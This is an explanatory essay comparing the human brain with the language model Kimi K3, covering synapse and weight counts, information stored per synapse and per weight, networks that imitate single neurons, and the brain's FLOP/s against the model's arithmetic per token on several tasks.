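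The calculation then uses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its 175 billion weights take up 700 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, and Byrnes guesses that they would compress to about 100 gigabytes with little loss. Byrnes also guesses that GPT-3 stores 100 times as much of this kind of material as any person does, which implies about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of a person's cortex and 10 gigabytes for all of it. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

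A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that this argument is circular because it assumes a 2022 language model already held everything needed for human-level language, when the amount of capacity needed is the hardest part of the question. Spare capacity might also help a brain learn, even if what it learns would fit in much less space. Byrnes replied by asking what the extra hundreds of gigabytes could contain, given that models for speech, images and movement also compress to a small size.

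The objection is right about capacity, and Byrnes conceded much of it in a correction added in 2024. He gave the example of a model with 100 billion weights that has trained on a single token, which has an enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. A brain might likewise need many more synapses while learning than it would need to store the same knowledge in compressed form. Byrnes also raised the limit on stored information to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes's argument is still a reason to doubt that people store vastly more facts than language models do, but we can't use it to work out how many weights a model needs to match a person.

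### When a partial comparison is fair

Comparing a model with part of the brain is reasonable when both do the same job and the count includes all the tissue that the job needs. A small model tested only on judging whether sentences are grammatical could fairly be compared with the language network. A speech recogniser could fairly be compared with the areas that turn sound into words, if researchers identified those areas by what they respond to rather than by their place on an old brain map. Each comparison would apply to only one task and would need a measure of how well the model and the brain perform it.

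For a general-purpose model, the ratio of synapses to weights depends largely on how much of the brain is counted. The language network has one or two synapses for each of Kimi K3's weights, Byrnes's tenth of the cortex has about five, and the whole brain has 36 to 115. The language network leaves out the tissue people use to reason, and the whole brain includes tissue for balance and breathing. A fair ratio lies somewhere between the language-network and whole-brain figures, but finding it would require mapping the tissue a person uses for everything the model can do and counting the synapses in it.

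## What one synapse stores and one neuron computes

All the ratios so far count one synapse as one weight. But a synapse might store much more or much less information than a weight, and a neuron might do far more with its inputs than multiply each by a number and add the results. If a synapse were worth a thousand weights, a ratio of 36 to 115 would understate the brain by a factor of a thousand.

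Information is measured in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes 1 bit, and choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. A synapse with two possible strengths would therefore store 1 bit, and one with 32 would store 5 bits.

### How many strengths a synapse can have

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, compared pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite, which happens occasionally. In the hippocampus, the larger the head of a spine, the stronger its synapse. Both synapses in a pair have received the same incoming spikes and belong to the same receiving cell, so if experience sets the strength of a synapse, the two spine heads should be the same size. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

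A reconstruction of rat hippocampus from electron microscope images covered a block measuring 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres. The block contained 449 synapses, and the 287 spines that lay completely inside it were measured. Ten pairs of spines shared both an axon and a dendrite, and tissue from two other rats supplied seven more pairs. The two spine heads in a pair were nearly identical in size. Their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was typically 0.083. It was 0.39 for spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, which were no more alike than spines paired at random.

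The largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinct sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer could tell neighbours apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in perception research. The number of sizes is then

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

where 1.015 comes from the 69% threshold. Each size is about 17% larger than the one before, and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

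A stricter threshold of 76% would give 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The small number of pairs is a bigger concern. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) used the ten pairs from the same block of tissue and put the typical coefficient of variation at 0.12. They also sorted the measured spines into bins instead of assuming that sizes filled the whole range evenly, and found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. Each synapse would store 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, and 4.1 bits given how common each size actually was. The older method was also more sensitive to individual measurements. Adding a single large spine from another data set would have raised its count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new count only from 24 to 25.

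Synapses elsewhere in the hippocampus seem to store less. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2015 method to the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring region, and found 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits. Half an hour after electrical stimulation that strengthens synapses, the figure was 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits. In the unstimulated tissue, though, pairs of spines that shared an axon and a dendrite were no more alike than random pairs, with a coefficient of variation of 0.46 for both. The method relies on such pairs being alike, so 2.7 bits may be too high. The bin method gives about 2 bits for the same region, according to *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning) is Nearly Maximized*.

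The plausible range is therefore about 2 to 4.7 bits per synapse. All of these measurements come from rat hippocampus, while most human synapses are in the neocortex. But Bartol and colleagues cite a reconstruction of mouse cortex in which paired spines were also similar in size, so the precision is probably not limited to the hippocampus.

A neuron can't read those bits all at once. A spike triggers the release of transmitter only some of the time, so one spike says little about how strong the synapse is. If p is the chance of release, pinning down the strength to within 8.3% takes

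n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

spikes. For p = 0.1 that is about 1,300 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes at one spike per second. For p = 0.5 it is 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. A computer reads the same value from a weight every time. The brain can avoid the wait by averaging over many synapses instead of over time, but then many synapses have to store roughly the same thing.

### How many bits a weight holds

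A weight commonly takes up 16 bits in a model's files, or 8 after rounding. To measure how much of that space training fills with information, researchers train models on material whose information content they know exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used controlled sets of facts in a fixed form, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), to measure how much knowledge language models store. A model that has learned which of 256 equally likely cities belongs in a fact stores 8 bits. They found that language models can store up to 2 bits of knowledge per weight, even when each weight is rounded to 8 bits, and can use this knowledge for other tasks. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

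In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues instead trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise it. A model gives a high probability to a sequence it has memorised, so someone with the model can encode that sequence in fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored. The researchers trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on increasing amounts of data until the saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

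Neither figure applies to every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels in which storage grew by only 0.78 bits per extra weight, although it describes its totals as amounts the models achieved, not as upper limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the earlier results as 2 to 4 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li also list training length and mixture-of-experts designs among the factors that affect capacity. Applying 2 to 3.6 bits to Kimi K3 is an extrapolation, because it has nearly 2,000 times as many weights as the largest model Morris and colleagues trained.

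With that warning, Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights would hold 0.56 to 1.0 × 10¹³ bits, or roughly a terabyte. At the low whole-brain estimate of 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain would hold about 8.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or just over 100 terabytes, which is 85 to 150 times as much as the model. The same brain has 65 synapses for each of the model's weights, so comparing bits instead raises the ratio by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. At 2 bits per synapse, the brain would hold 36 to 65 times as much as Kimi K3. On these figures, one synapse stores about as much as 0.5 to 2.5 weights.

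The measurements for synapses and weights are of different kinds. Bartol and colleagues counted the synapse sizes that an observer with an electron microscope could tell apart. The equivalent for a weight would be the number of values its format allows, which is 256 for an 8-bit weight. Allen-Zhu and Li, and Morris and colleagues, instead measured how much information the trained model could reproduce. The same kind of measurement for synapses would almost certainly give less than 4.7 bits, just as it gives less than 8 for weights. So 8.5 × 10¹⁴ bits is closer to the synapses' raw capacity than to the amount of information stored in them.

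### The information in the wiring

A brain also learns by growing new synapses and losing old ones, and which neurons a synapse connects stores information too. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives an upper limit in bits for each kind of storage. The limit for strength is log₂ of the number of possible strengths, and the limit for wiring is log₂ of the number of neurons on which a new synapse could grow. If any of the cortex's 16 billion neurons were a possible partner, wiring could store up to 34 bits, about seven times as much as a synapse's size can store.

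Multiplying 34 bits by the number of synapses would overcount, because the order in which we list a neuron's partners doesn't matter. Choosing k partners out of N takes about k × log₂(2.72 × N/k) bits when N is much larger than k. With 7,000 synapses and 16 billion candidates, this gives 23 bits per synapse. The figure is lower still because an axon can't reach most of the cortex. If only 100,000 neurons were within reach, the wiring would add about 5 bits per synapse.

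| System | Units | Bits per unit | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, facts | 2.78 × 10¹² weights | 2 | 5.6 × 10¹² |
| Kimi K3, random data | 2.78 × 10¹² weights | 3.6 | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, strengths only, low figure | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 2 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Brain, strengths only, high figure | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 4.7 | 8.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Brain, strengths and wiring, 100,000 candidates | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
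| Brain, strengths and wiring, 16 billion candidates | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 27 | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ |

Counting the wiring might therefore double the brain's total or multiply it by six. But a lot of that information is not knowledge. Genes and chance determine much of the wiring, and a random wiring diagram takes more bits to write down than an orderly one. The number of bits also depends on what we choose to record. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes three kinds of synapse map, from one that lists only which neurons connect to one that adds the position and shape of every synapse. The most detailed map needs more storage, even though it describes the same brain with the same memories.

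A language model doesn't store extra information in the pattern of its connections, because its engineers fix that pattern before training. Training can effectively remove a connection by moving its weight close to zero, but the measured 2 to 3.6 bits per weight already include any information stored that way.

### What a person remembers

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory without counting synapses. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports that people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and were later tested on it. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material showed how much they had remembered rather than guessed. They retained about 2 bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to about 10⁹ bits,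 or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime.

This is tiny compared with the totals in the table. The brain would have about 180,000 synapses for every bit the person remembers. Kimi K3, with its smaller physical store, could hold 5,600 to 10,000 times as much as Landauer's person. That ratio is not absurd for factual knowledge. No person could come close to memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model could do so with about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

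Part of the gap exists because Landauer's tests measured only how much people retained of new material. Subtracting the scores of people who hadn't seen the material also removed whatever everyone already knew, so knowing how to ride a bicycle, recognise a friend's walk or understand English contributes little or nothing to the 10⁹ bits. Byrnes's guess of 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex covers more than such tests can measure and is 80 times higher, but it is still only about a ten-thousandth of the brain's physical capacity.

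The rest of the gap has to do with how brains store information. Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant, so having many synapses doesn't prove that they all add to memory. Redundancy makes sense when a single synapse is so unreliable. The theory of structural plasticity draws the same distinction between the information an ideal observer could read from the synapses and the information a network can safely recover through the firing of its own neurons, which is the only information the brain can use.

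New memories also damage old ones. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, studied synapses with a limited number of strengths, in which new memories overwrite old ones. If each new memory reset a random 1% of the synapses, about half of those holding the first memory would have been reset after 70 more. Changing fewer synapses each time would slow the loss, but each memory would then leave a weaker trace. Even so, Barrett and van Rossum calculated that, with realistic numbers of synapses per neuron, synapses with few strengths can store about as much as ones whose strength varies continuously and without limit.

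Both 8.5 × 10¹⁴ bits and 10⁹ bits can be reasonable estimates of what the brain stores, because the first is for the states the synapses can be in and the second is for the new material a person can later recognise. Dividing Kimi K3's usable knowledge by each gives results that differ by a factor of 850,000. It therefore means very little to claim that the brain stores more or less than a language model without specifying which quantity is meant.

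### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The inputs to a real neuron interact before they reach the cell body, so a synapse's arithmetic differs from that of a single weight in the artificial units that McCulloch and Pitts inspired. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of dendrite research, describes 2003 work by Poirazi and Mel showing that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron takes a network with at least two layers. The first layer represents the separate dendritic branches, and the second represents the cell body, where the branches meet.

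Early studies of this kind tried to match a neuron's average firing rate. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, tried the harder task of predicting a neuron's output millisecond by millisecond. They fed random patterns of spikes to a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained artificial networks to produce the same output from the same input. The smallest network that did well had seven layers. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* gives the width of each layer as 128 units, for a total of almost 900 artificial units to model one neuron. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gives the depth needed as five to eight layers.

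Most of that depth came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. It opens fully only if transmitter arrives while the membrane around it is already excited, so neighbouring synapses that are active together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In an early version of the study, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) found that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) could imitate the neuron when its NMDA receptors were removed. With the receptors restored, the network needed seven layers.

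The seven-layer network may have needed around 10 million weights only because it was the wrong kind of network for imitating a neuron. A network with no built-in memory of its own past needs many weights to reproduce something as simple as a voltage that fades over 25 milliseconds. Multiplying 10 million weights by the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ weights, nearly 60,000 times as many as Kimi K3 has, but this may therefore overstate the number needed to imitate the cortex.

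In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues tested this by designing a network that resembles a neuron. Their ELM neuron has internal values that fade at different speeds, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell, and a small network with one hidden layer determines how the inputs change those values. A second version, Branch-ELM, first sums groups of neighbouring inputs, much as a dendritic branch does. Both learned to predict the spikes of the same simulated rat neuron to the standard that Beniaguev and colleagues had set. The simulated neuron has 1,278 input channels, which represent its synapses.

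| Imitation of the rat neuron | Weights | Weights per simulated synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | 7,800 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 210 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 6 |

All four networks imitate the same cell, and the number of weights per synapse falls by a factor of more than 1,000 from the first row to the last. Even 6 weights per synapse may be too many for a real neuron. Branch-ELM has one weight for each of its 1,278 synapses, and its other 6,700 or so weights describe how the cell combines their inputs. A neuron in the human neocortex has over 9,000 synapses on average. If the number of other weights stayed at 6,700, imitating such a neuron would take about 1.7 weights per synapse. A larger cell might need more of these other weights, though, and a better design might need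 fewer.

A simulation of the cortex also wouldn't need to store the 6,700 weights separately for every neuron. The weights describe how dendrites and channels behave, and these are similar in neurons of the same type. The simulation could keep a few sets of weights and use each set for millions of cells, adjusting for differences in shape. Only the strengths and positions of the synapses would have to differ from neuron to neuron, because those are what experience changes.

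A neuron still behaves like a small network. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer from their model, its predictions became much worse. The model also needed 10 to 20 fading values, while most simple neuron models have only a few.

### The 2026 study of human neurons

In July 2026 the same group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem was in the news again, this time for work on human neurons. In the press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, Steigman (2026) wrote that human neurons can perform much more complex computations than those of other mammals, and suggested this as a possible explanation for human cognitive abilities. The underlying paper, *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences.

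The method turns the 2021 study around. Instead of looking for a network big enough to imitate a neuron, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the preprint of the paper, kept the network fixed at three layers of 128 units and measured how well it could imitate different neurons. They simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons. To score a network, they used the AUC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Then they converted the AUC into a complexity index:

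index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

The index is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22, and every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron. *FCI neuron TCNs* (2026), the group's data release, contains all 24 published scores.

The difference is real, but its size is hard to judge from the index. The averages convert back to an AUC of about 0.994 for the human neurons and 0.997 for the rat neurons. The network does rather well on both. It wrongly rates about 6 in 1,000 spike-free milliseconds above a typical real spike when it imitates a human neuron, and about 3 in 1,000 for a rat neuron.

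Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to the human neurons' larger dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more sharply to voltage. The total area of a neuron's dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. When the researchers gave the human neurons rat synapses, the gap shrank, but the human neurons were still more complex on average.

The press release claims more than this evidence supports. Twelve rat neurons can't show how humans differ from mammals in general, and a chimpanzee or a whale might have neurons as complex as ours. The index also can't be converted into a number of weights per human neuron, because the imitating network was the same size throughout. Fitting Branch-ELM to the human neurons would give a number to compare with the 8,000 for the rat.

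### Whether a task needs every millisecond

A more basic limitation of imitation studies, even with a smaller network, is that they measure how hard it is to reproduce everything a neuron does, when a brain may depend on only a small part of it. A network would need many weights to predict the exact voltage in a transistor from moment to moment, but a computer depends only on whether the transistor is on or off. A real neuron that received the same spikes twice probably wouldn't even respond with the same timing to the millisecond, because synapses release transmitter at random.

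Recordings from animals give some support to this objection. According to *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks*, the responses of many neurons depend almost linearly on what the animal senses or does. If a weighted sum predicts most of what a neuron contributes to a task, most of the fine detail that the deep networks had to learn may be irrelevant to that task. But linear responses alone can't rule out that the neuron did complicated work to produce a simple result.

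The best reply is evidence that a neuron can use its complexity. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint, presents a method called TwinProp, which trains a deep network to imitate a simulated rat neuron. TwinProp then uses this network to work out how to change the strengths and positions of the neuron's synapses so that the neuron performs a chosen task. A single simulated neuron learned to classify images and sounds much better than an artificial unit or a simple spiking model. It also learned 10-bit parity, the task of telling whether the number of active inputs out of ten is odd. Performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or collapsed the dendrites.

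This answers part of the objection. The neuron can compute with the interactions in its dendrites, so they are not just noise for an imitator to copy. But an algorithm chose the strengths and positions of those synapses, so the result shows what a neuron could do with the right settings. Whether neurons in a living brain find such settings is still open, and TwinProp gives predictions that experimenters could test.

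Parity also lets us compare the neuron's ability with a specific number of artificial units and weights. The result is impressive because no single artificial unit can solve parity. For ten inputs, a network with one hidden layer of ten units can. The first hidden unit switches on if at least one input is active, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third and so on, giving 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. This network needs 100 weights into the hidden units and 10 out of them, plus a threshold for each unit. A cortical pyramidal neuron can match many artificial units on this task, but it has thousands of synapses, far more than the network has weights, so the result gives no reason to count each synapse as more than one weight.

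## One second of a brain and the tokens of Kimi K3, in operations

A brain runs all the time, while Kimi K3 does arithmetic only when it has a token to process. Comparing them requires the brain's operations per second, the model's operations per token, and a speed or task that connects the two. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, a person reading a long text uses hundreds of times as many operations as Kimi K3 does for the same text. For an hour of office work, either could use more, depending on which end of Carlsmith's range is right.

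### From spikes to FLOP/s

Carlsmith's main estimate uses what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which is based on a computer model of the brain's cells that is just detailed enough to perform the same tasks as the brain. A process inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so the model can leave out all other processes.

Most of those signals are spikes arriving at synapses, and the first step is to count them:

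spikes through synapses per second = synapses × spikes per neuron per second

With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second.

Many earlier estimates assumed that neurons fire around 100 times per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain could not supply the energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith cites a 2003 study by Lennie, who calculated the energy each spike uses and estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex. At 1.8 per second, spiking would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings from living animals often show higher rates, perhaps because electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

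The next step is the cost of each event. At the low end it is 1 FLOP. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer has nothing to multiply and only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's potential. In a real cell, though, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar put the cost of reproducing that time course at 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as the high end, which leaves room for other details such as the random release of transmitter. The two ends are then

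low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

high: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low and high estimates differ by four orders of magnitude: one from the synapse count, one from the firing rate and two from the number of operations per spike. Better anatomical estimates put the whole brain at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which narrows the range to between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

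The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The top of that range covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, which takes about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond. Simpler models, which add up the inputs and fire at a threshold, need only 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, Carlsmith's range comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as for the synapses. Adding the two doubles the total, which is a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

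The operations the brain uses for learning are harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how it learns. Carlsmith points out that gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. Energy use suggests a similar estimate, since over half of the energy in the neocortex goes on ordinary signalling between neurons, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, mostly because they are slower or less precise than spikes.

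### Why "enough" does not mean "equivalent"

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are personal judgements from a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith warns that the choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

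Other methods give a much wider range of estimates. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain, but scaling up the compute used by neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information sets a looser upper limit of about 10²² erasures per second for a brain running on 20 watts.

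None of these numbers is uniquely equivalent to the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the steel bridge's job, and a cleverer design might need far fewer, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is". Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may be enough for everything a brain does, but it doesn't measure what happens in the brain or set a minimum for any particular task, so running on less doesn't show that a model falls short of a brain.

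### The arithmetic in one token

Kimi K3 uses 104.2 billion weights for each token, so by the rule of 2 FLOP per weight, a token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large Chinese open model, has 49 billion active weights according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so it needs less than half as many FLOP per token.

Attention adds to this. In 69 of its 93 layers, Kimi K3 uses a form called Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of separate keys and values for every earlier token. Each of these layers has 96 heads, which are copies of the attention step that run in parallel on shorter lists. SemiAnalysis, in its article on *Kimi K3*, estimates that updating and reading the summary takes about 7 × D² FLOP per head, where D is the length of a head's lists. With D = 128, the 69 layers together take 7.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. This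 is less than 0.4% of the FLOP needed for the weights, and it does not grow with the length of the text.

The other 24 layers use full attention, and their cost grows with the text. Going by the configuration of *Kimi K3*, each head compares a query of 192 numbers with the key of every earlier token, then combines values of 128 numbers. For a text of n tokens so far,

attention FLOP per token ≈ 2 × 24 × 96 × (192 + 128) × n ≈ 1.5 million × n

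With 1,000 tokens of context, attention to earlier tokens adds less than 1% to the operations for the weights. It equals them at about 140,000 tokens, and is seven times as large at the model's limit of just over a million. If all 93 layers used full attention, the two would be equal at about 37,000 tokens. For Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, doubling the number of attention heads would have increased the operations for inference by 83% at 128,000 tokens, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025).

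Moonshot could not replace the remaining 24 layers with running summaries without losing details, because a running summary has a fixed size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to retrieve exact items from a long sequence. A network with only a small running summary got 99.4% of the items wrong, and adding one layer of full attention reduced the errors to zero.

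The formula above applies when Kimi K3 reads text. When it writes, the program can work directly from compressed keys and values, which saves memory but makes each head handle lists of 576 and 512 numbers instead of 192 and 128. Attention then takes about 5 million × n operations, so a token written at the end of a long text can take several times as many operations as a token read there.

### Fixing a speed or a task

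Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would pay for about 4,800 Kimi K3 tokens every second. That doesn't mean a brain does the work of 4,800 tokens in a second, since nobody reads or writes anywhere near that fast. The division only converts one unit into another. To find out which system uses more arithmetic, we have to fix either the speed at which Kimi K3 runs or a task that both complete. For a task, the comparison is

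ratio = (brain FLOP/s × seconds the person takes) / (FLOP per token × tokens the model processes)

The table gives this ratio for three cases. A ratio above 1 means the brain uses more operations. The first case compares one second of brain activity with one second of Kimi K3 writing at 50 tokens per second.

| Case | Kimi K3's arithmetic | Ratio if the brain is 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
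|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second, 50 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹³ FLOP | 1 | 96 | 9,600 |
| Reading a million tokens in short pieces | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 8.6 | 860 | 86,000 |
| Reading a million tokens as one text | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.9 | 190 | 19,000 |
| An hour's task, a million tokens written | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.17 | 17 | 1,700 |

### One second of writing

At 50 tokens per second, one stream of text from Kimi K3 takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, has run the model faster, at about 113 tokens per second for a single stream and about 423 with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together.

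At 423 tokens per second, the tokens that Kimi K3 keeps account for 8.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The total is higher, because the model also does arithmetic for proposed tokens that it rejects. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the same weights can use about as much arithmetic as a brain or nine times as much, depending on the speed. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ or more, it uses more than the model at either speed. A per-second figure is useful for working out how much hardware a conversation needs, but much less useful for working out how much arithmetic a piece of thinking takes.

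### Reading a million tokens

A million tokens is about 700,000 words, or several long novels. At about 240 words per minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading, a person would need about 50 hours to read them. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in those 50 hours (180,000 seconds).

Kimi K3 needs 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process a million tokens split into short, separate texts. If the tokens form one long text, attention adds another 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The brain uses 860 times as much arithmetic as the model in the first case and 190 times as much in the second.

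Kimi K3 uses fewer operations than the brain even at the low end of Carlsmith's range, though only by a factor of about two when it reads everything as one text. The two would be equal if the brain figure were about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, half of Carlsmith's low end. This is the only one of the three cases in which the same system uses fewer operations across the whole range.

The ratio covers reading the text once. A person's synapses change during those 50 hours, and Carlsmith's estimate includes the operations used in learning, whereas Kimi K3's weights stay fixed as it reads. A person may also stop to think about a hard passage, while the model passes each token through its layers once unless someone asks it to do more.

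### An hour's task

At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, a person working for an hour uses 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If Kimi K3 writes a million tokens to do the same job, it uses about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about a seventeenth as much. At 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain, Kimi K3 uses nearly six times as much as the person. The two are equal at about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range, so we can't tell from these figures alone which uses less arithmetic for an hour's work.

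The model's total is uncertain too. If it generated all million tokens in one continuous text, using compressed keys and values, attention would raise the total to about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to the person's 3.6 × 10¹⁸.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran *Kimi K3* on long office tasks that required spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents. On average, the model wrote 120,000 tokens per task, over 83 turns and 56 minutes. That is far less than a million tokens, but the model also had to read files and the results of its own actions.

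The prices allow a rough estimate of how many input tokens the model processed. A task cost $10.57 on average, of which $1.80 paid for 120,000 output tokens at $15 per million. The other $8.77 paid for input, at $3 per million for new tokens and $0.30 per million for tokens that the service had already processed in an earlier turn. According to Moonshot's launch post for *Kimi K3*, more than 90% of input tokens in coding work are of the second kind. If the share here was 90%, an average task used about 15 million input tokens, of which 1.5 million were new.

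On that estimate, Kimi K3 processed about 1.7 million tokens per task, more than 90% of which it read. Its average turn would have started with about 185,000 tokens of context, enough for attention to more than double the computation. The total is roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of what a human brain would perform in an hour at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The assumption of a million tokens was about right, but the calculation based on it left out most of the computation for attention.

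The weakest part of that comparison is the assumption that a person would take an hour, which is based on the 56 minutes the model took. A person might need an eight-hour workday for the same task, and their brain would then perform eight times as many operations. Kimi K3 also met only 51% of the grading criteria, so a person who did the job well would have produced better work.

The gap is larger for work that takes a person much longer than it takes the model. Moonshot describes an astrophysics project that Kimi K3 finished in about two hours and that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end for the brain, 40 to 80 working hours come to 1.4 to 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough for 7 to 14 million Kimi K3 tokens, not counting attention. A single stream at 113 tokens per second writes about 800,000 tokens in two hours, so unless the model also read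 many millions more, it used less arithmetic than the researcher's brain would have. But Moonshot chose this example to promote its model and made its own estimate of the researcher's time.

### Hidden reasoning, parallel attempts and shared chips

Kimi K3 reasons in text before it answers, and those tokens take as many operations as any others, so counting only the words on the screen underestimates its arithmetic. Artificial Analysis's page about *Kimi K3* reports a wait of 74 seconds for the first token of an answer at maximum effort and 6 seconds at low effort. If the model spends those 74 seconds writing at 50 tokens per second, it produces 3,700 tokens of reasoning before the answer. An answer of 200 tokens then takes about 20 times as many operations as its length suggests.

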